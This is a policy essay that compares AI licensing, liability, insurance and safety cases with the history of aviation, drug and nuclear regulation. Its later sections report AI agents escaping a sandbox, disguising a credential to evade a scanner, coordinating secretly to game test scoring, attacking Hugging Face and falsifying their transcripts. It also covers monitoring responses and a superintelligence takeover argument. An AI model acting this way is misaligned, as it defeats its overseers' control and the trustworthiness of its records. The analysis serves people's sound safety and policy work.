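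In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Both aircraft were certified and in working order. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first among the causes. The agency had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on earlier recommendations.

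The collision followed many warnings. Homendy (2026), the board's chair, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes in under five years. Tracking data showed airplanes and helicopters passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. An FAA system for spotting such risks produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers, who looked mainly for broken rules, classified none of them as a near collision. The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation, so no separate regulator was responsible for making it act on the warnings.

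### Drugs

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the federal government could act only once a medicine was on sale. In 1916 its chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake oil liniment and found that it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley was fined $20, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object in time, normally within 60 days, the company could go ahead. OpenAI now proposes a similar default for AI models.

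FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used the 1938 law to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. In 1962 Congress ended approval by default, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it. Congress also began requiring proof that a drug was effective, in addition to proof that it was safe. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, because the drug did help people sleep.

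The economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law in 1973. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He found little evidence that the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs, and concluded that it had harmed patients more than it had helped them.

Peltzman's before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas made a better test in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. They found that research productivity fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The stricter American law therefore probably explains part of the decline, but something else was reducing the number of new drugs in both countries. Peltzman also seems to have underestimated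 the number of useless drugs. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962, it found roughly 1,000 ineffective.

A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. The first mistake produces identifiable victims and congressional hearings. People who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it existed, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

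How cautious drug regulators should be depends on the disease. The usual statistical standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial by luck. A higher threshold would let through more useless drugs, but a trial with the same number of patients would also reject fewer drugs that work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on the burden of each disease to weigh the two errors. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they treated as having no existing therapy, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. By this measure, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

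Amodei accepts much of this criticism about drugs. In his essay, he asks the FDA to speed up because he expects AI to produce many more good drugs than the present system can handle. He wants strict rules for frontier models because he thinks a wrong approval could be catastrophic. But nobody has data on wrongly approving a model and wrongly rejecting one comparable to the data Isakov and colleagues had for cancer drugs.

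### Nuclear power

Crawford's fear of an approval agency comes largely from nuclear power, where the case against licensing is strongest. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear energy causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal causes about 25, mostly from air pollution. A rule that stops a reactor and keeps a coal plant running can therefore kill people. But nuclear power's low death rate may be partly due to the precautions that critics consider excessive.

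American reactors became much more expensive during the 1970s, partly because of regulation. The NRC and its predecessor changed their requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to redesign and sometimes tear out finished work. Delays also added interest, since a utility that has borrowed $5 billion at 10 per cent pays $500 million for each year its reactor stands unfinished.

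American utilities lost interest in new reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which critics and supporters often treat as the turning point. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, interest rates were high, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour, though regulation may have caused some of those expenses. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that construction costs there had fallen.

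The more recent expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia also suggests that licensing was only part of the problem. The NRC licensed two new reactors there in 2012, when the owners expected to spend about $14 billion. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion. Most of the overrun came after the licence, as the builders struggled with an unfinished design and poor management, and the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt.

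Nuclear operators also built a private inspection system. After Three Mile Island they realised that an accident at one company's plant could close everyone's, and within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades stay confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000, though the NRC was also tightening its own oversight over the same period.

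Peer pressure did not always work. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, argues that utilities took its inspections seriously partly because they knew the government could step in.

Congress and the president have since tried to make licensing faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors and required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In December 2025 NRC staff completed the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the 27 they had scheduled. No one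 will know whether the faster reviews miss anything until the new reactors have run for years.

### Who gains from a licence

Critics of AI licensing also doubt the motives of companies that ask for it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen draws a comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. He thinks some AI executives are like the bootleggers and would gain from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and free models. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him attributing warnings about AI to a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

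Reactions to Amodei's essay followed these lines. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted on the first day that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In August, Sacks called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such limits (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

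The histories give Sacks some support. Thomas found in 1990 that FDA rules had badly damaged research productivity at small drug companies, while large ones gained more from the reduced competition than they lost. Aviation is an even clearer case. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a scheduled airline and granted none. Congress began dismantling that system in 1978 but kept safety certification, and flying kept getting safer as new airlines entered the market. A government can therefore license for safety without protecting established companies, provided the agency has no power to limit competition.

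Amodei replied to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker in an August post, saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that burden the leading companies and spare smaller ones. The framework's revenue and spending thresholds do exempt start-ups. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious danger, and not on its own opinion of a model's risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. These limits answer much of the capture objection, but the exemption would also let a small developer with a dangerous model escape the rules, which will matter more as training gets cheaper. Anthropic says legislators may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do.

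In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model under a badly defined safety standard, citing a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI and expects it to invite regulatory capture and political favouritism. But it judged the White House's improvised control over releases worse than formal licensing, because companies had no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

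## Whether AI can be made safe in the same ways

After every car or plane crash, there have still been people around to find out what went wrong and fix it. OpenAI's safety strategy assumes the same will be true of AI accidents. Its harshest critics think the accident that matters most will leave nobody alive to investigate it.

### OpenAI's case for small steps

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's free chatbots, because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) explains why the company changed its mind. It had pictured artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental work a person can, as arriving in one jump, which would have made earlier systems useful mainly for practising caution. It now expects a series of gradually better systems, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next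 one safe. Releasing them also gives society time to adapt and reveals misuse that laboratory tests miss.

OpenAI says it might test a model only in secure settings, or offer it only to trusted users, if the model's risks became unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, thought the statement still favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Drug regulators instead withhold approval until there is evidence that a drug is safe.

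OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of the strategy. The company let some staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was supposed to post its results only on an internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated computer it ran on, and posted the results on a public website. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

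OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. These were unusually good conditions for learning from use, because the model had few users and OpenAI could switch it off.

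### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue against relying on this process in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They argue that engineers can't reliably give a model the goals they intend, or find the faulty part when it misbehaves, because they train it instead of designing it part by part. The book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, contrasts this with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. According to the supplement, an AI company only retrains the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

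If a company built a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours, the system would have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, and it would be capable enough to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would kill everyone, leaving nobody to repair the design.

In their view, experiments on weaker systems don't remove the problem, because any experiment that people are sure to survive involves an AI that can't yet overpower them. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Yudkowsky also points to the Mars Observer probe, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapour had probably leaked during eleven months of weightless flight, which no test on Earth had reproduced, and NASA understood its probe far better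 than AI companies understand their models.

Crawford doubts that anyone can reason usefully about scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off. His doubt is reasonable, since nobody has seen one, but it counts against confident optimism as much as against confident pessimism. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't require a sudden takeoff, because a slower one could still leave too little time to respond. The German army took days to cross the Ardennes in 1940, and France still had no time to rebuild its defences.

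A stronger reply is that there will be a first critical try, but the danger depends on how much people can learn before it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that this is a question of degree, which the essay gives no way to settle. Researchers can study dangerous tendencies that appear early in weaker systems, and if the tendencies appear late, those systems may be able to do a lot of safety work first. First tries also sometimes succeed. Viking 1 landed successfully on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, although Yudkowsky uses it as an example because a faulty software update cut it off from Earth six years later. But NASA knew the physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a trained model will behave when it becomes much more capable.

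Yudkowsky and Soares allow that there may be warnings, but they expect people to explain them away or draw the wrong lesson. They note that COVID did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, even though a laboratory leak was a plausible cause.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies as separate agents, without the full safeguards on its customers' models, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and the agents were mainly trying to learn how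 the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had misunderstood the scoring, so the break-in could not have improved their results, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some agents refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical". The attack did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes, though a hospital or a bank might have fared worse.

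OpenAI had missed several chances to stop it. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server that held the board. Security staff rebuilt the server, erasing the board without grasping its importance. Testing resumed, and agents soon made another board. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. The next day, OpenAI's investigators connected the alarm to the intrusion. That same day, the company published its account of the long-running model, saying the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

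OpenAI had learned something useful from that model but had not applied it everywhere. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Similarly, United did not share its warning before the 1974 TWA crash.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It also made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This response is evidence for OpenAI's view that weaker systems give warnings people can use.

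People who want AI development to slow down drew a different lesson. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. The round-up also quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. In that case, the incident couldn't show that such training fails.

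The possibility that agents will falsify their own records is more troubling for learning in use. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were falsified in places, so that an agent appeared to have run one command when it had run another. The trials were small, and the falsifications were aimed at the automated scorer, not at human investigators. But crash investigators can assume that the aircraft did not alter its flight recorder, and AI investigators may no longer be able to assume the same about an agent's records.

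The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have covered it, and customers could not have reported its faults. Outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate. The Decoder reported that METR, the evaluation group where Wijk and Cotra work, wants companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to investigate or review the worst ones.

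### Making developers pay

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's own account may help the state, because in it the company concedes that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

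Liability can therefore discourage the candour that learning depends on. Congress limits this problem in aviation by barring plaintiffs from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in damages suits.

Liability also weakens when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose only the $500 billion it has, so its expected loss is $50 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. Workers' compensation avoided this problem because an employer could usually afford to pay for an injured worker.

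In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for harm from dangerous AI even if they had been careful, and requiring them to carry insurance. When an AI caused a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If the imaginary company also had a 1-in-10 chance of causing such a near miss, damages of $50 billion would raise its expected bill to the full $5 billion.

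The Hugging Face break-in resembles the accidents Weil has in mind, since it did little damage but suggested a greater danger. But a court would have to estimate that danger, and experts disagree enormously about it. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. Weil's best precedent is from 1993, when the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. His plan would still do nothing about a catastrophe that happened without an earlier near miss.

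Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, and since 1975 it has also required them to contribute to a shared fund if there is a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together now cover about $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to pay for anything beyond that.

### Insurers and private certifiers

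The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Fire insurers similarly inspected mills before they backed Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers could price these risks because boilers burst and buildings burned often, and usually one at a time, so they learned from each claim without being ruined by it.

But insurers could improve only the boilers that owners chose to insure. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote binding rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code, which states and cities gradually adopted as law.

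AI insurers have no record of catastrophic losses, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. They have started by covering ordinary failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, much as fire insurers once relied on standards and testing from Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

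Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which could pay for large claims over a faulty chatbot but only a tiny share of the losses from a catastrophe.

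Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a different reward for good behaviour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The auditors in the White House Accord offer no such protection. Ball's proposal would remove some of the pressure that Weil wants to increase, though it would not protect a developer in a case like Hugging Face, where the developer's own agents did the damage.

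If companies choose their certifier, certifiers can compete by being lenient. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and its clients would then lose their legal protection. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how serious the risk of leniency is. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and rechecked. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less.

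The Gujarat findings support the random assignment that Anthropic suggested for its evaluators. But the Gujarat researchers could go back and measure a chimney's emissions with a meter, and nobody has a comparable instrument for catastrophic AI risk.

### Safety cases

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its installation was safe enough to operate. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. The operator had to identify what accidents could happen on its own platform, explain how it would prevent or survive them, and get the regulator to accept the argument.

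Reported oil and gas leaks fell in the years that followed, and no British platform has since had a disaster as bad as Piper Alpha. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the regulator's database of leaks began only in 1992, such disasters were already very rare, and operators adopted other safety measures at the same time.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, less than two years after its safety case was completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, which probably caused the fire.

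Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format encourages this mistake, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She wants engineers to search for ways the system could cause harm and design them out from the start. In *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020), she argues that software is safe or unsafe only as part of a larger system. The Hugging Face incident fits her point, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents in separate sandboxes could all reach the same server.

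Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, asks AI developers to say where and how a system will operate before they assess its risk. Her *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) takes this idea from self-driving cars, which a company might approve only for certain roads and weather. By that standard, a developer could make a safety case for a model that sorts hospital appointments, but not for a general-purpose chatbot across all its possible uses.

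Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things AI has to safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models' own actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The company published outside criticism from METR with it. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that a later report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

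In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk, as of July, of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. An oil platform's safety case can stay valid for years if the platform hardly changes, but an argument that rests on a model's limited abilities needs replacing when the company trains a more capable model.
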